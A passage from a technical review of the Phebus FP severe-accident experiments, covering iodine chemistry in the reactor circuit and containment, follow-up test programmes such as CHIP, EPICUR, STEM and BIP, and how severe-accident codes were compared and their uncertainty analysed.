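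One reason is that reactions take time. For a simple reaction between substances A and B,

rate = k [A][B]

where the brackets denote concentrations and *k* usually falls as the gas cools. Halving both concentrations cuts the rate to a quarter. In the U-tube the gas lost hundreds of degrees in well under a second, so a reaction that equilibrium calculations treat as complete may have stopped partway. Clément and Zeyen considered this the most likely explanation for the early gaseous iodine. It would also explain why FPT0, with its very low fission product concentrations, had more gaseous iodine than FPT1. VICTORIA can imitate the effect crudely by switching off selected reactions below a set temperature or concentration.

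Calculations would need accurate input data even if they treated reaction rates perfectly. Published vapour pressures for some compounds differ by orders of magnitude. In equilibrium calculations, hydrogen iodide forms from the small amount of iodine left after most of it has reacted with metals, so a slight error in the metals' share produces a large error in the calculated amount of hydrogen iodide. Analysts could greatly change the calculated early gas fraction by varying only the cadmium release within the limits of the measurements.

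### The CHIP tests and later work

Because the Phebus tests could not separate these causes, IRSN built CHIP, a laboratory line for studying circuit chemistry without radioactive fuel. Gregoire and Mutelle, in *Experimental Study of the [B, CS, I, O, H]*, describe a horizontal tube 3.5 metres long. The experimenters mixed iodine, caesium hydroxide and other vapours with steam at up to 1,600 °C, then cooled the mixture to 150 °C in 11 to 12 seconds. Filters caught the particles and an alkaline solution caught the gaseous iodine. A separate line used toluene to pick out molecular iodine.

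In earlier tests on a smaller line, the experimenters had used only caesium and iodine, with two to three caesium atoms for each iodine atom. All the iodine came out as caesium iodide, even though the gas took only 8 seconds to pass through. Slow reactions alone therefore did not leave iodine as a gas under those conditions, and the team then added elements that might compete for the caesium.

| Element added | Caesium atoms per iodine atom | Atoms of added element per caesium atom | Iodine leaving as gas |
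|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–3 | – | None detected |
| Boron | 2.3 | 19 | About 1% |
| Molybdenum | 3.3 | More than 2 | Up to 70% |

Molybdenum was much more effective than boron, even in far smaller quantities. Gregoire and Mutelle estimate that 60 to 70% of the gaseous iodine in the molybdenum test was molecular iodine, with the rest probably hydrogen iodide or a similar compound. They suggest that boron matters only in very large excess, such as when a boron carbide rod breaks down.

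The 70% figure does not apply directly to a reactor. A sampling line at the cold end gave 56 to 57%, perhaps because some of the gas stuck to pipes and filters. The mixture also contained no cadmium or silver to capture the iodine, and it had more molybdenum per caesium atom than FPT1. *Analysis of the iodine gas phase*, another study from the CHIP programme, found the effect highly sensitive to this ratio. Many of the caesium compounds in the CHIP particles also contained more molybdenum than the simple molybdate in the Phebus calculations.

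The surrounding gas also affects the form of the iodine. *Studies on the role of molybdenum on iodine transport in the RCS* (reactor coolant system) reports experiments by IRSN and the Finnish institute VTT in oxidizing gas and in gas dominated by hydrogen. Molybdenum promoted gaseous iodine in the oxidizing gas, but caesium iodide remained the main form when hydrogen dominated. ASTEC reproduced the form of the iodine well. The experiments established that molybdenum can take caesium away from iodine and leave the iodine as a gas, which Phebus could show only indirectly.

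Later work also confirmed that reaction rates matter. Grégoire, Délicat and colleagues (2017) found in *Study of the iodine kinetics in thermal conditions of a RCS* that reactions between iodine, steam, hydrogen and oxygen might not reach equilibrium under accident conditions, and they developed a set of reaction rates for them. *Advances in mechanistic understanding of iodine behaviour in PHEBUS-FP tests* describes how IRSN calculated rates for this system from quantum chemistry and checked them against small experiments. In *Advances in the understanding of molybdenum effect on iodine and caesium reactivity*, Gouëllo, Hokkinen and Kärkelä (2020) at VTT studied reactions that occur after the elements have condensed.

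With these rates, modellers no longer have to assume that the iodine reactions reach equilibrium. To calculate how much gaseous iodine leaves the circuit in a particular accident, they still need to know when the core releases cadmium, silver and molybdenum, and how much of each.

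## How aerosols and iodine behaved in the containment vessel

Jones and colleagues report that the mass of airborne particles in the containment vessel peaked during the large releases late in each test and then fell quickly. In FPT0, 30% of it remained after 1,000 seconds. Many particles settled under gravity. Others drifted with the steam flowing towards the cooled condensers, a process called diffusiophoresis. According to Clément and Zeyen, most of the mass ended up on the floor and most of the rest on the condensing surfaces. About 2% stuck to the walls in FPT1.

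Simple codes that treated the containment vessel as a single well-mixed volume calculated its average gas temperature and pressure well. The best calculations of FPT1 matched the measured temperature to within about 2.5 °C and the pressure to within 0.1 bar. Analysts who divided the vessel into many volumes, or calculated the gas flow in detail, did no better on these averages.

The errors grew late in the settling phase, when the codes tended to underestimate both the removal rate and the size of the particles. By 8.3 hours about 90 grams had settled in FPT1, while the calculated amounts ranged from 40 to 110 grams. The Joint Research Centre matched both the removal rate and the particle size by assuming dense, compact spheres. But nobody had measured the particles' effective density, so the match is weak evidence for that assumption. The codes also missed details such as the extra caesium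 on the condensers. The centre reproduced this by separately tracking particles that had entered at different times and so had different compositions.

### The sump as the expected end point

Iodine was much harder to explain. According to *State of the Art Report on Iodine Chemistry* (Clément, Cantrel and colleagues, 2007), a review for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), the reactor siting rules of the 1960s assumed that half the core's iodine would be in the containment immediately, and that 91% of that would be molecular iodine, I₂, which is a gas under these conditions. By 1995, after the research that followed Three Mile Island, the standard American assumption was that about 95% of the iodine would arrive as particles of caesium iodide.

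Those particles would settle or wash into the sump, the pool at the bottom of the building, and dissolve as iodide ions, I⁻. Radiation breaks water molecules into reactive fragments, which convert some of the iodide to molecular iodine. Molecular iodine can escape into the air, but it also reacts with water:

I₂ + H₂O ⇌ HOI + I⁻ + H⁺

Alkaline water contains few hydrogen ions (H⁺), so this reaction runs to the right and the iodine stays dissolved. In acidic water, more of the iodine remains as I₂ and escapes. Plants can therefore add chemicals that keep the sump alkaline. The NRC explains that, on this view, only the sump could replenish the gaseous iodine in the building, so if the sump stayed alkaline, the gas would fall to a level too low to matter for safety.

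### A gas level that stopped falling

In Phebus, gaseous iodine was in the vessel while the bundle was still melting, because some had already formed in the cooling circuit. After the main release, its concentration fell roughly exponentially, as expected, but then stopped falling. Clément and Zeyen give average long-term levels in FPT0 and FPT1 of 0.055 to 0.094% of the iodine originally in the bundle. *An Overview of the Iodine Behaviour in the Two First Phebus Tests* (Jacquemain, 1999) reported that FPT1 confirmed the main features of FPT0. *Iodine behaviour under LWR accident conditions* calls the results of the two tests "immensely challenging".

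The FPT1 bundle held 1.12 grams of iodine, of which only 0.6 to 1 milligram remained in the air as gas. FPT0 had about thirty times less iodine, yet a similar fraction stayed airborne. The amount of gas seems to have risen roughly in proportion to the total iodine, which suggests a balance between the processes that produced gaseous iodine and those that removed it. A fixed background of contamination would have made up a much larger share of the iodine in FPT0.

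A steady level also developed in FPT2 and FPT3, and the NRC reports that it could last up to 96 hours. Usually less than 5% of the iodine entered the vessel as gas in tests with a silver-indium-cadmium control rod, compared with about 80% in FPT3, which had a boron carbide rod. Airborne iodine in FPT3 then decreased about three times as fast as caesium and tellurium, mainly because it deposited on the painted condensers.

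The sump was alkaline in FPT2 and acidic in the other three tests, but the level of gaseous iodine steadied in all four. The operators also changed the temperature of the sump water. The iodine level in the air fell when the water evaporated and rose when steam condensed into it, whereas evaporation should have raised the level if the sump had been supplying the gas. The NRC concluded that iodine in the sump probably played no part in maintaining the level.

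### Silver in the water

Silver from the control rod explains why the acidic sumps of FPT0 and FPT1 released so little iodine. The particles carried it into the water, where it formed silver iodide, a solid that barely dissolves:

2 Ag + I₂ → 2 AgI

Ag₂O + 2 I⁻ + 2 H⁺ → 2 AgI + H₂O

The second reaction is especially effective because it removes iodide before radiation can turn it into gas. But it needs silver oxide, and silver probably leaves the cooling circuit as metal. Its effect in a plant would depend on how much silver oxidizes, whether other materials coat the silver particles, and whether the particles stay suspended or sink to the bottom of the sump. Clément and colleagues also describe Swiss experiments in which beta radiation broke down silver iodide, by amounts that varied widely with the conditions.

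The Phebus results therefore do not show that acidity is unimportant in every sump. FPT0 and FPT1 had acidic water with plenty of silver, and FPT2 had alkaline water. FPT3 had acidic water without the silver from a control rod, so the case against the sump as a source of iodine is weaker there. The question matters in practice because the chemicals that make a sump alkaline can react with debris from pipe insulation and help block the sump screens. Leaving out the chemicals might solve that problem, but the NRC noted that nobody had tested the chemical effects of debris in untreated sump water.

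### Iodine in the paint

With the sump largely ruled out, the painted condensers were the most likely source. The NRC reports that more than 15% of the iodine released into the vessel interacted with their epoxy paint. Researchers had long known that such paint absorbs molecular iodine (I₂) and that heating alone does not easily drive it out. Radiation, however, releases some of the iodine as I₂ and some as organic iodides, such as methyl iodide (CH₃I), which contain carbon from the paint.

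Iodine that arrives as particles can also join this exchange. The chemicals in the sump do not reach the film of condensed water on a painted wall, and the film can turn acidic because radiation makes nitric acid from air. In a real plant, irradiated cable insulation can add hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. Iodide that dissolves in the film becomes molecular iodine and soaks into the paint.

Radiation produces ozone and other reactive substances from the air, and these convert gaseous iodine released from the paint into iodine oxides. The oxides form particles about 0.01 micrometres across, which grow to about 0.1 micrometres if there is little other aerosol. The particles are too small to settle at a significant rate, but they can drift to a wet surface, dissolve and enter the paint again. Gaseous iodine reaches its steady level when the paint and other sources supply it as fast as these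 processes remove it.

Specialists had disagreed for years about where organic iodides come from. Some emphasized reactions in the sump between iodine and solvents that leak from submerged paint, while others emphasized paint exposed to the air. The Phebus results supported the second explanation, at least when silver has removed most of the iodine from solution. Organic iodides were the main gaseous form of iodine at the end of FPT0 and FPT1, whereas molecular iodine dominated in FPT2 and FPT3.

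### A simple balance between air and paint

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a vessel contains a volume *V* of gas and a painted area *A*, and that the only exchange is between the two. If *C* is the concentration of iodine in the gas, the paint takes up iodine at the rate *AvC*, where *v* is an uptake velocity. If the paint holds an amount *P*, it releases iodine at the rate *kP*. At the steady level the two rates are equal, so

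P = AvC / k

The total amount of iodine in the exchange is *M* = *VC* + *P*, which gives

C = M / (V + Av/k)

For a fixed amount of iodine, more paint leaves less iodine in the gas. The paint acts like an extra gas volume of *Av/k*, where *A* is the paint area, *v* is the uptake velocity and *k* is the release rate. With 10 cubic metres of gas, 1 square metre of paint, an uptake velocity of 1 millimetre per second and a release rate of 10⁻⁷ per second, the extra volume is 10,000 cubic metres and about 0.1% of the iodine is in the gas. This share falls to 0.05% with 2 square metres of paint and rises to 1% with a tenth of a square metre.

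The calculation leaves out two effects that make a large painted area less helpful. More paint can capture iodine that would otherwise end up in the sump, which increases *M*. Some of the iodine also leaves the paint as organic iodide. If the paint reabsorbed none of this, and radiation destroyed it in the air at a rate *d*, its concentration would be *k′P*/(*dV*), where *k′* is the rate at which the paint releases it. Once the paint holds nearly all the iodine, adding more paint no longer lowers this concentration.

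All the main iodine codes model surfaces using an uptake velocity and a release rate. Clément and colleagues found that users in international exercises chose widely different values for both. Measuring these two quantities better became a main aim of later experiments.

### The International Source Term Programme

IRSN, the CEA and EDF launched the International Source Term Programme to answer questions raised by the integral tests. The European Commission supported it, and the NRC took part. Clément and Zeyen explain that the programme's priorities followed those of EURSAFE, a European project on the remaining uncertainties in severe accident research. The programme covered iodine, boron carbide, air reaching the fuel, and the release of fission products, and it included the CHIP, BECARRE and MOZART tests.

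IRSN had used the Phebus results to reassess S3, the reference source term for a filtered release. The estimated release of organic iodine stayed about the same for 900-megawatt reactors, but IRSN had to raise it by a factor of two or three for the 1,300- and 1,400-megawatt reactors. Two of the most important quantities were poorly known: how much gaseous iodine left the cooling circuit, which CHIP addressed, and how much organic iodide formed on paint, which EPICUR addressed.

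Framatome ANP, a reactor manufacturer, carried out a third set of iodine tests, PARIS, for IRSN to study iodine reactions in irradiated air. The tests used vessels of about 1 litre. Earlier experiments had used far more iodine than a containment would hold after an accident, so their results might not apply at low concentrations. PARIS therefore used very small amounts of iodine, together with steam and samples of paint, steel and silver.

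### EPICUR and STEM

In EPICUR, IRSN places an iodine-loaded sample in a vessel next to a strong cobalt-60 gamma-ray source. Gas of controlled temperature and humidity flows over the sample and carries away whatever escapes. A series of traps separates particles, molecular iodine and organic iodides, while detectors follow the build-up of radioactive iodine in each trap.

The first tests typically lasted 8 hours and used a French epoxy paint, Ripolin. They confirmed that irradiated paint releases both molecular and organic iodine, and that the release stops when the irradiation does. The paint absorbed very little dissolved iodide without radiation, but irradiating the solution produced a form of iodine, probably I₂, that the paint absorbed readily.

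IRSN then ran longer tests in the Source Term Evaluation and Mitigation (STEM) project, which began in 2011 under the NEA. The partners included EDF, the NRC and institutes from Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany and Korea. The final report, *Improving Evaluations of Source Terms for Severe Accidents at Nuclear Installations* (NEA, 2020), covers 18 iodine tests, each with at least 30 hours of exposure.

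| Iodine on the sample | Surface | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular iodine (6 tests) | Epoxy paint | Fast release for up to 10 hours, then much slower |
| Caesium iodide (7 tests) | Quartz or steel | Almost all released in air at 50% humidity |
| | Epoxy paint | 15 to 77% released |
| Cadmium iodide (1 test) | Quartz | About 98% released |
| Iodine oxides (4 tests) | Quartz or epoxy paint | Partly unstable; four times as much released from paint as from quartz |

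Caesium iodide particles released gaseous iodine under radiation even when they lay on bare steel, which showed that paint is not essential. Paint retained some of this iodine, probably by reabsorbing it. Analysts had suspected such a source in Phebus but had been unable to measure it. A code that leaves out gas release from settled iodine particles can therefore underestimate gaseous iodine, even in a building with little exposed paint.

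The release from iodine-loaded paint also varied in ways that a single value of *k* cannot represent. When IRSN raised the relative humidity from 20 to 60%, the share of iodine that became organic iodide fell to about a third. The release of molecular iodine fell by a factor of more than five when the temperature was raised from 80 to 120 °C, and also when the radiation dose rate was roughly tripled. IRSN suggests that the iodine penetrates the paint more deeply or binds to it more firmly under these conditions. A hotter or more radioactive containment would therefore not necessarily have more gaseous iodine.

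STEM also included 22 tests on ruthenium, which becomes volatile in air. In conditions resembling a reactor's cooling circuit, about 2% of the ruthenium left the test tube as gas. That share could have risen in longer tests, because deposits in the tube were still evaporating when the tests ended.

### The Canadian tests and the age of the paint

Canadian researchers studied the same exchange in the Behaviour of Iodine Project (BIP), also under the NEA. They measured how fast samples absorbed radioactive iodine, then irradiated other samples in a closed vessel and analysed the gas at intervals. In EPICUR, flowing gas removes each product soon after it forms, so the test measures release, whereas in a closed vessel the products accumulate until they break down as fast as they form. Modellers need both methods because they measure different parts of the balance.

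The first phase ended with the NEA's *Behaviour of Iodine Project* (2012), which found that water absorbed by the paint strongly affected the uptake of iodine and the formation of organic iodide. In the second phase, the team tested simpler polymers that resemble parts of the paint. Many of the paint's chemical groups took part in the reactions, so no single ingredient was responsible.

Most of these samples were much newer than the paint in a working reactor, which may be decades old. The third phase, from 2016 to 2019, therefore concentrated on ageing. According to the NEA's *Behaviour of Iodine Project 3* (2023), 11 countries took part, with a budget of 1 million euros, half of it from Canada. The team carried out nearly 100 tests. They compared new paint with samples they had stored for years, heated with or without steam, or irradiated beforehand.

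Older samples of Amerlock, an American epoxy paint, absorbed iodine more slowly. Each ageing method alone changed the uptake velocity by less than a factor of two, but heating combined with irradiation had a larger effect. Aged paint also produced less methyl iodide. Slower uptake may leave more molecular iodine in the air, but the drop in methyl iodide helps safety because filters trap molecular iodine more easily. Irradiating Ripolin, another paint, beforehand did not measurably change its iodine uptake.

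The team also found that the rubber seal in its original irradiation vessel was producing methyl iodide, especially late in the tests. A new vessel without the seal gave lower concentrations, but the effects of ageing remained. The finding also matters for real plants, which contain many other organic materials, such as cable coatings.

### Open questions after BIP and STEM

Specialists still disagree about how much methyl iodide forms in the air itself, from molecular iodine and gases such as methane. Some codes treat this as a major source. In the third phase of BIP, the amount appeared to be small, but high concentrations of molecular iodine interfered with the measurements. IRSN studied the methane reaction again in ESTER, which ran from September 2020 to March 2025. The project had partners from seven countries and a budget of 3.144 million euros, according to the NEA's *Experiments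 on Source Term for Delayed Releases (ESTER) Project*. The partners ran the methane tests in EPICUR, and used CHIP and samples from real fuel to study how deposits in the cooling circuit become airborne again.

STEM-2, a four-year continuation of STEM, studied aged paint and the stability of iodine oxides. *Modeling of the decomposition of iodine oxides aerosols (IOx) in the containment* (Bosland and Leroy, 2025) later described a model of how iodine oxide particles break down depending on temperature, humidity and radiation. Iodine oxides had been one of the main gaps in calculations of Phebus. When Bosland, Weber and colleagues (2012) compared French and German calculations of iodine in FPT1, both teams identified the formation of iodine oxides and organic iodides as poorly understood.

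The next joint project, FORESEEN, will study new types of fuel and cladding that contain chromium. ASNR, the successor to IRSN, and Idaho National Laboratory are to lead it for five years, and the NEA expected it to start by early 2026. Researchers have also proposed an EPICUR test for small reactors whose main components share one vessel. SNETP's *STORM Project* describes a plan to use the equipment from ESTER to irradiate caesium iodide under the conditions expected in such reactors.

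### From a 10-cubic-metre vessel to a reactor building

A 900-megawatt core contains roughly 12 kilograms of iodine. If 0.05 to 0.1% of it stayed in the air as gas, as in Phebus, that would be 6 to 12 grams. The NRC rejects this kind of direct scaling, citing the Phebus vessel's different surfaces and lack of cables, as well as radiation dose rates and the age of the paint.

A full-size building of the same shape would have one-seventeenth of the painted area per cubic metre. In the illustrative balance, this would raise the airborne share from 0.1% to about 1.7% if *v* and *k* stayed the same. Painted equipment inside the building would reduce that share, and a different paint could raise or lower it.

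Clément and colleagues list several test series besides Phebus, including Canadian tests in the Radioiodine Test Facility and the French CAIMAN tests. In all of them, gaseous iodine levelled off within hours or days when conditions were constant. This is good evidence that the steady level is a general result of competing reactions rather than a peculiarity of one vessel, though it does not show how high the level would be in a plant.

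Modellers measure reactions per square metre of surface and use the results to estimate what would happen on the surfaces of a real building. According to the NEA (2021), the second phase of BIP aimed partly to develop a common understanding of how to do this with confidence. Experimenters can study humidity and condensation at an intermediate scale in the 60-cubic-metre vessel of the German THAI facility. A real building has many rooms, but Weber notes that iodine models have mostly assumed a well-mixed atmosphere.

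The uncertainty remains large. Clément and colleagues suggested that codes should predict the amount of gaseous iodine to within a factor of ten. Simple models of organic iodide from paint already differed from the laboratory data by that much. In the third phase of BIP, analysts used six codes to calculate the same hypothetical accident. All six predicted more airborne iodine when organic iodide from paint was included. But when analysts changed the uptake velocity of molecular iodine, the amount of organic iodide rose in some codes and fell in others. More measurements of *v* alone will not settle such a disagreement, because the codes include different reactions.

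### What passes through a vent filter

Most particles would have settled by the time French operators opened a filtered vent, so the remaining gaseous iodine would matter more. Clément and colleagues report that some venting systems trap particles very well, molecular iodine poorly and organic iodides hardly at all. The filter's benefit therefore depends on which form of gaseous iodine dominates, and in FPT0 and FPT1 it was organic iodides.

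Venting would also leave the source in place, because the paint holds 99.9% of the iodine in the illustrative balance. If operators replaced all the gas in the vessel with clean air, iodine from the paint would restore about two thirds of the original concentration within three hours. The total release would therefore depend on how much gas left the building over the whole period of venting or slow leakage.

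The NRC notes that particles as fine as the iodine oxide ones are difficult to filter, and that the water pools some reactors use to condense steam also remove them poorly. They would be easier to remove if they first stuck to larger particles, but few of those may remain in the air by the time operators open the vent.

Iodine can also escape from a filter that has already trapped it. PASSAM, a European project on filters and other ways to reduce releases, tested the sand beds and metal pre-filters installed at all French nuclear power plants. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* states that caesium iodide trapped in the sand was unstable under accident conditions and could cause a delayed release. In filters that bubble the gas through water, the water must stay alkaline to prevent a delayed release of iodine.

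## How the data were analysed jointly and used in computer codes and regulation

While IPSN was preparing FPT0, code developers, analysts and safety bodies across Europe were keen to help plan and interpret the tests. Jones and colleagues recount that the Joint Research Centre (JRC) responded by setting up three Interpretation Circles. The circles dealt only with technical questions and left decisions to the programme's committees. Participation was voluntary and open to partners from outside Europe.

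### The Interpretation Circles at work

The bundle circle studied how the rods heated up, reacted and moved, and what they released. The circuit and containment circle tracked the released material through the pipes and studied how steam and aerosols behaved in the containment vessel. The containment chemistry circle focused on how gaseous iodine reacted with paint, steel and sump water over the following days.

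Before each test, members calculated how it would probably run. Afterwards they helped to explain the measurements and repeated the calculations with the actual test conditions. Each team used the codes it knew best. Some were system codes, which cover a whole accident in simplified form, and others were detailed codes for one part of it. The advance calculations were a demanding check on the models because nobody could adjust them to fit results that did not yet exist. For example, analysts found the fault in their models of cladding failure because FPT0 produced hydrogen faster than they had predicted.

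Dividing the work also made errors easier to locate. Members of the circuit and containment circle could start from a release reconstructed from measurements, so a mistake in a fuel model did not affect the test of a circuit model. An analyst studying a hypothetical accident in a power reactor has no such measurements and must calculate the whole sequence.

The circuit and containment circle had more than 40 active members at its height. They met every spring and autumn, usually alternating between places near the JRC's site at Petten in the Netherlands and near Cadarache. Six groups submitted calculations of FPT0 to the circle, and 13 did so for FPT1. Mueller, Toth and colleagues gave the joint account of the FPT0 fuel bundle in *Final Interpretation Report of the PHEBUS test FPT0 (Bundle Aspects)*. Eight of its 20 authors worked at IRSN. The others included staff of the JRC, the German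 safety organization GRS, the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) and the Nuclear Safety Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, although Russia was not among the programme's funding partners.

Volunteers could also stop before they had settled a question. The measurements in the pipe just above the bundle were so incomplete that analysts could defend many different assumptions. Members eventually stopped submitting new calculations of that section for FPT0 and FPT1. The circle's final report on the two tests appeared in 2008, 12 years after FPT1.

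### European money for the analysts

At first, only national organizations paid for this work. The European Commission's research programmes later covered part of the cost for some participants, and membership of the circles grew strongly. The first project the Commission helped fund was PHEBEN, which Jones, Haste and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking release, circuit and containment codes against Phebus FP* as a concerted action with eleven partners. The partners compared code results with the measured releases and with the behaviour of the material in the circuit and containment. In a concerted action, the Commission normally paid for coordination, such as meetings, and the partners paid for their own research.

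Its successor, PHEBEN2, was a shared-cost action, in which the Commission also paid part of the cost of the research. According to *Validation of severe accident codes against Phebus FP for plant applications*, it had 13 partners. They first used detailed codes to work out what had happened in the tests, then ran the simpler codes that analysts use for whole plants to identify their strengths and weaknesses. The intended products listed on CORDIS were guidelines for using the codes and an indication of how large an error to expect. Users of plant codes needed both because a code that matches a Phebus test well may still be inaccurate for a reactor.

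The third project, THENPHEBISP, was a two-year network that began in December 2001. Its main purpose was an international comparison of FPT1 calculations. According to the project description on CORDIS, a second aim was to spread knowledge from the Phebus programme through Europe and beyond.

### ISP-46, the international comparison on FPT1

In an International Standard Problem (ISP), the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) invites teams to calculate the same experiment from a common specification. IRSN coordinated the 46th, ISP-46, which used FPT1. *First lessons from OECD/CSNI ISP-46* (Clément and Haste, 2003) describes it as the first opportunity to assess whole-accident codes on a single experiment that ran from early fuel damage to the late phase, when a molten pool forms.

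Clément, Haste and colleagues (2003) report in *Thematic network for a Phebus FPT-1 international standard problem (THENPHEBISP)* that 33 organizations from 23 countries and international bodies took part. The organizations used 15 codes and submitted 47 base-case and 21 best-estimate calculations. A base case normally uses the standard settings and level of detail of a plant study, while a best-estimate calculation lets the team refine them. Jones and colleagues put the number of submissions at 49, probably because they counted differently.

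ISP-46 was an open exercise, so the teams could see the measured results before they did their calculations. IPSN had issued its final report on FPT1 in 2000. The table summarizes how well the calculations matched the experiment, according to Clément and colleagues.

| Part of the test | Calculated well | Calculated poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel bundle | Temperatures; hydrogen production; final state of the bundle, if the user chose a suitable collapse temperature | – |
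| Release from the fuel | Total release of volatile fission products | Timing of that release; less volatile elements; silver, indium, cadmium and tin |
| Cooling circuit | Total amount retained | Where the deposits formed; volatility of some elements; gaseous iodine |
| Containment | Temperature, pressure and flow; how fast aerosols disappeared from the air | Share removed by each process; organic iodine |

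The codes predicted totals better than timing, location and chemical form. An accurate total is enough to estimate how much hydrogen a containment must withstand, though the rate of production also matters if the plant has devices to remove the gas. Timing matters more for iodine, because its chemical form depends on which metals are in the gas at the same moment. A code that predicts the right total release of cadmium but at the wrong time can therefore still get the iodine chemistry wrong.

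Errors also passed from one stage to the next. Jones and colleagues report that calculations that included the bundle often overestimated the temperature of gas entering the circuit and miscalculated the release of control rod materials. Clément and colleagues found that the accuracy of the containment iodine calculation depended strongly on the release and transport calculated upstream. A poor iodine result could therefore arise even if the containment model was sound. No code reproduced the gaseous iodine at the circuit outlet, so every full calculation began the containment stage with a wrong input.

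If a code predicts that 30% of the aerosol is deposited in the steam generator tubes when the true figure is 15%, it predicts that 70% reaches the containment instead of 85%, an underestimate of about 18%. This error is in the unsafe direction, but it is small compared with the factor of ten within which specialists hoped to predict gaseous iodine.

The comparisons covered FPT2 as well as FPT1. In *Benchmark Study on Fuel Bundle Degradation in the Phebus FPT2 Test*, Tóth, Bieliauskas and colleagues (2010) used seven codes to calculate the fuel damage in FPT2 from test conditions that IRSN supplied. They mainly compared the codes with one another and used only selected measurements. Such a comparison can show where models differ, but codes can also produce the same wrong answer.

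### Tuning and the skill of the user

In an open exercise, analysts know the experimental results and can tune a code's settings to match them. The clearest example in ISP-46 was the temperature at which the fuel loses its shape. With a suitable value, the codes matched the final state of the bundle well. Clément and colleagues warned that the same value was unlikely to suit every plant study, and advised analysts to repeat plant calculations with different values to see how much the results changed.

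A match with one measurement is weak evidence for a model if the user can freely adjust one of its parameters. The evidence is stronger if the same value also fits other measurements, or a test whose results the user has not seen. The collapse temperature has some of this stronger support because one range fits all the Phebus bundles, but tests on bundles of twenty short rods do not cover all the combinations of steam supply and materials possible in a reactor.

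Many analysts matched the Phebus tests better by switching off the reaction between tellurium and the pipe walls in their codes, but this did not explain the results. If the tellurium in the tests had already reacted with other elements, its reaction with the walls might still matter in an accident where those elements were scarce. The adjusted codes would then overestimate how much tellurium reaches the containment.

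A blind exercise, in which the organizers hold back the results, would have prevented this kind of adjustment, but it would also have made it harder for teams to find out during the exercise why their calculations went wrong. ISP-46 was better suited to diagnosing codes than to showing how accurately they would predict an unknown accident.

In *Assessment of the MELCOR Code Against PHEBUS Experiment FPT-1*, PSI analysts described running the code with modelling practices as close as possible to those they used for power plants. Such a calculation may fit the experiment less well than a carefully adjusted one, but it gives a better idea of the errors to expect in a plant study.

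A code's user affects the result even without deliberate tuning, because the user has to divide the plant into volumes, choose among optional models and decide what to do when a calculation crashes. Clément (2003) wrote in *Summary of the Phébus-FP Interpretation Status* that predicting an accident depends on the users' skill as well as on the codes, and that the Phebus work had improved both. The benefit to users is hard to measure, but it is one of the stronger arguments for having many organizations calculate the same test instead of leaving it to the code's developers.

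### The MUSA exercise on uncertainty

Two decades after ISP-46, analysts returned to FPT1 to estimate the uncertainty in their calculations, which a single calculation does not show. The European project MUSA (Management and Uncertainties of Severe Accidents) aimed to develop a common way of doing this. It began in June 2019 with 28 organizations from 16 countries, coordinated by the Spanish research centre CIEMAT. *Main outcomes of the Phebus FPT1 uncertainty and sensitivity analysis* (Mascari, Bersano and colleagues, 2023) describes how 17 partners practised on FPT1 before turning to reactors and spent fuel pools. Eleven of them used MELCOR and four used ASTEC. The other codes were the German code AC², the industry code MAAP and RELAP/SCDAPSIM, which one partner ran alongside ASTEC.

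The partners all used the same basic method. An analyst lists the inputs whose values are uncertain, such as the shape of the aerosol particles, and gives each a range and a probability distribution. A program then runs the accident code many times, drawing a new random value for each input before each run, and stores the results. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the chosen inputs cause.

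A formula published by the statistician Samuel Wilks in the 1940s gives the number of runs needed. For *N* random runs, the confidence *β* that at least a share *α* of all possible results lies between the smallest and largest result obtained is

β = 1 − Nα^(N−1) + (N−1)α^N

For 95% confidence that the range covers 95% of possible results, *N* must be at least 93, however many inputs the analyst varies. The formula assumes that the analyst is interested in a single result. One partner pointed out that the results of one accident calculation, such as the iodine release and the aerosol mass, may depend on each other, which would complicate using the formula for several results at once.

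Mascari and colleagues describe a comparison by three Italian teams. The teams used the same version of MELCOR and the same input file, obtained from the NRC, but each linked the code to its uncertainty software in its own way. They varied eight quantities that affect aerosols and planned 130 runs each, to allow for failures. The table shows the calculated peak mass of airborne aerosol in the containment vessel.

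| Team | Failed runs out of 130 | Smallest peak (g) | Mean peak (g) | Largest peak (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapienza University of Rome | 16 | 16 | 63 | 131 |
| ENEA | 10 | 21 | 67 | 135 |
| University of Pisa | 17 | 23 | 70 | 148 |

The teams' mean peaks differ by at most about 11%, so the choice of software mattered little. Within each team's results, however, the largest peak was between 6.5 and 8.3 times the smallest, even though the teams varied only aerosol properties, not fuel damage or chemistry. The factor that describes how readily irregular particles collide and clump had the strongest influence, and a higher value gave a lower peak.

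The measured aerosol mass lay inside all three ranges. This was partly to be expected, because the teams had checked that their standard calculation agreed well with the experiment before varying the inputs. *First Outcomes from the PHEBUS FPT1 Uncertainty Application* (Mascari, Bersano and colleagues, 2022) gives another example, in which the measured amount of iodine suspended in the containment mostly fell outside the calculated range. The method allows only for uncertainties that the analyst has listed. If a code lacks a reaction, varying its other inputs may never produce the right answer, and the range will be narrower than it should be.

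Failed runs caused another difficulty. If a code crashes mainly when certain inputs are high, discarding those runs removes part of the range the analyst meant to explore. For one code, changing a single aerosol setting reduced the failures from 80% of the runs to none. The 2022 paper cites this as evidence that the user's choice of standard values and ranges for the inputs matters a great deal. The partners agreed that they needed a sound statistical way to handle failed runs, but did not settle on one.

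The exercise also identified inputs that deserve attention in plant studies, including the temperature at which the oxide shell on the cladding fails, the formula for the reaction of cladding with steam, and the surface area through which fission products leave the fuel. Other influential inputs were specific to the experiment. The thermal conductivity of the zirconia sleeve around the bundle affected nearly all the main results, but no power reactor has such a sleeve. Analysts therefore cannot apply an uncertainty range from Phebus directly to a plant.

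The MUSA partners chose different inputs and did not set out to rank the codes or compare their accuracy, so the exercise was not a new test of the codes against FPT1. Several MELCOR users started from input files supplied by the NRC or by Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the code, so their results were not independent of one another. The exercise also left out the last two phases of FPT1, in which the Phebus team washed the deposits into the sump and studied the iodine chemistry. It therefore did little to reduce the uncertainty about how iodine in paint returns to the air.

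Computing time may limit the use of the method for power plants. One team completed a full set of runs in 60 to 90 minutes with a fast version of MAAP. PSI needed almost 23 days with MELCOR on a desktop computer, and an accident in a complete plant can last much longer than a Phebus test.

### What the NRC changed in MELCOR

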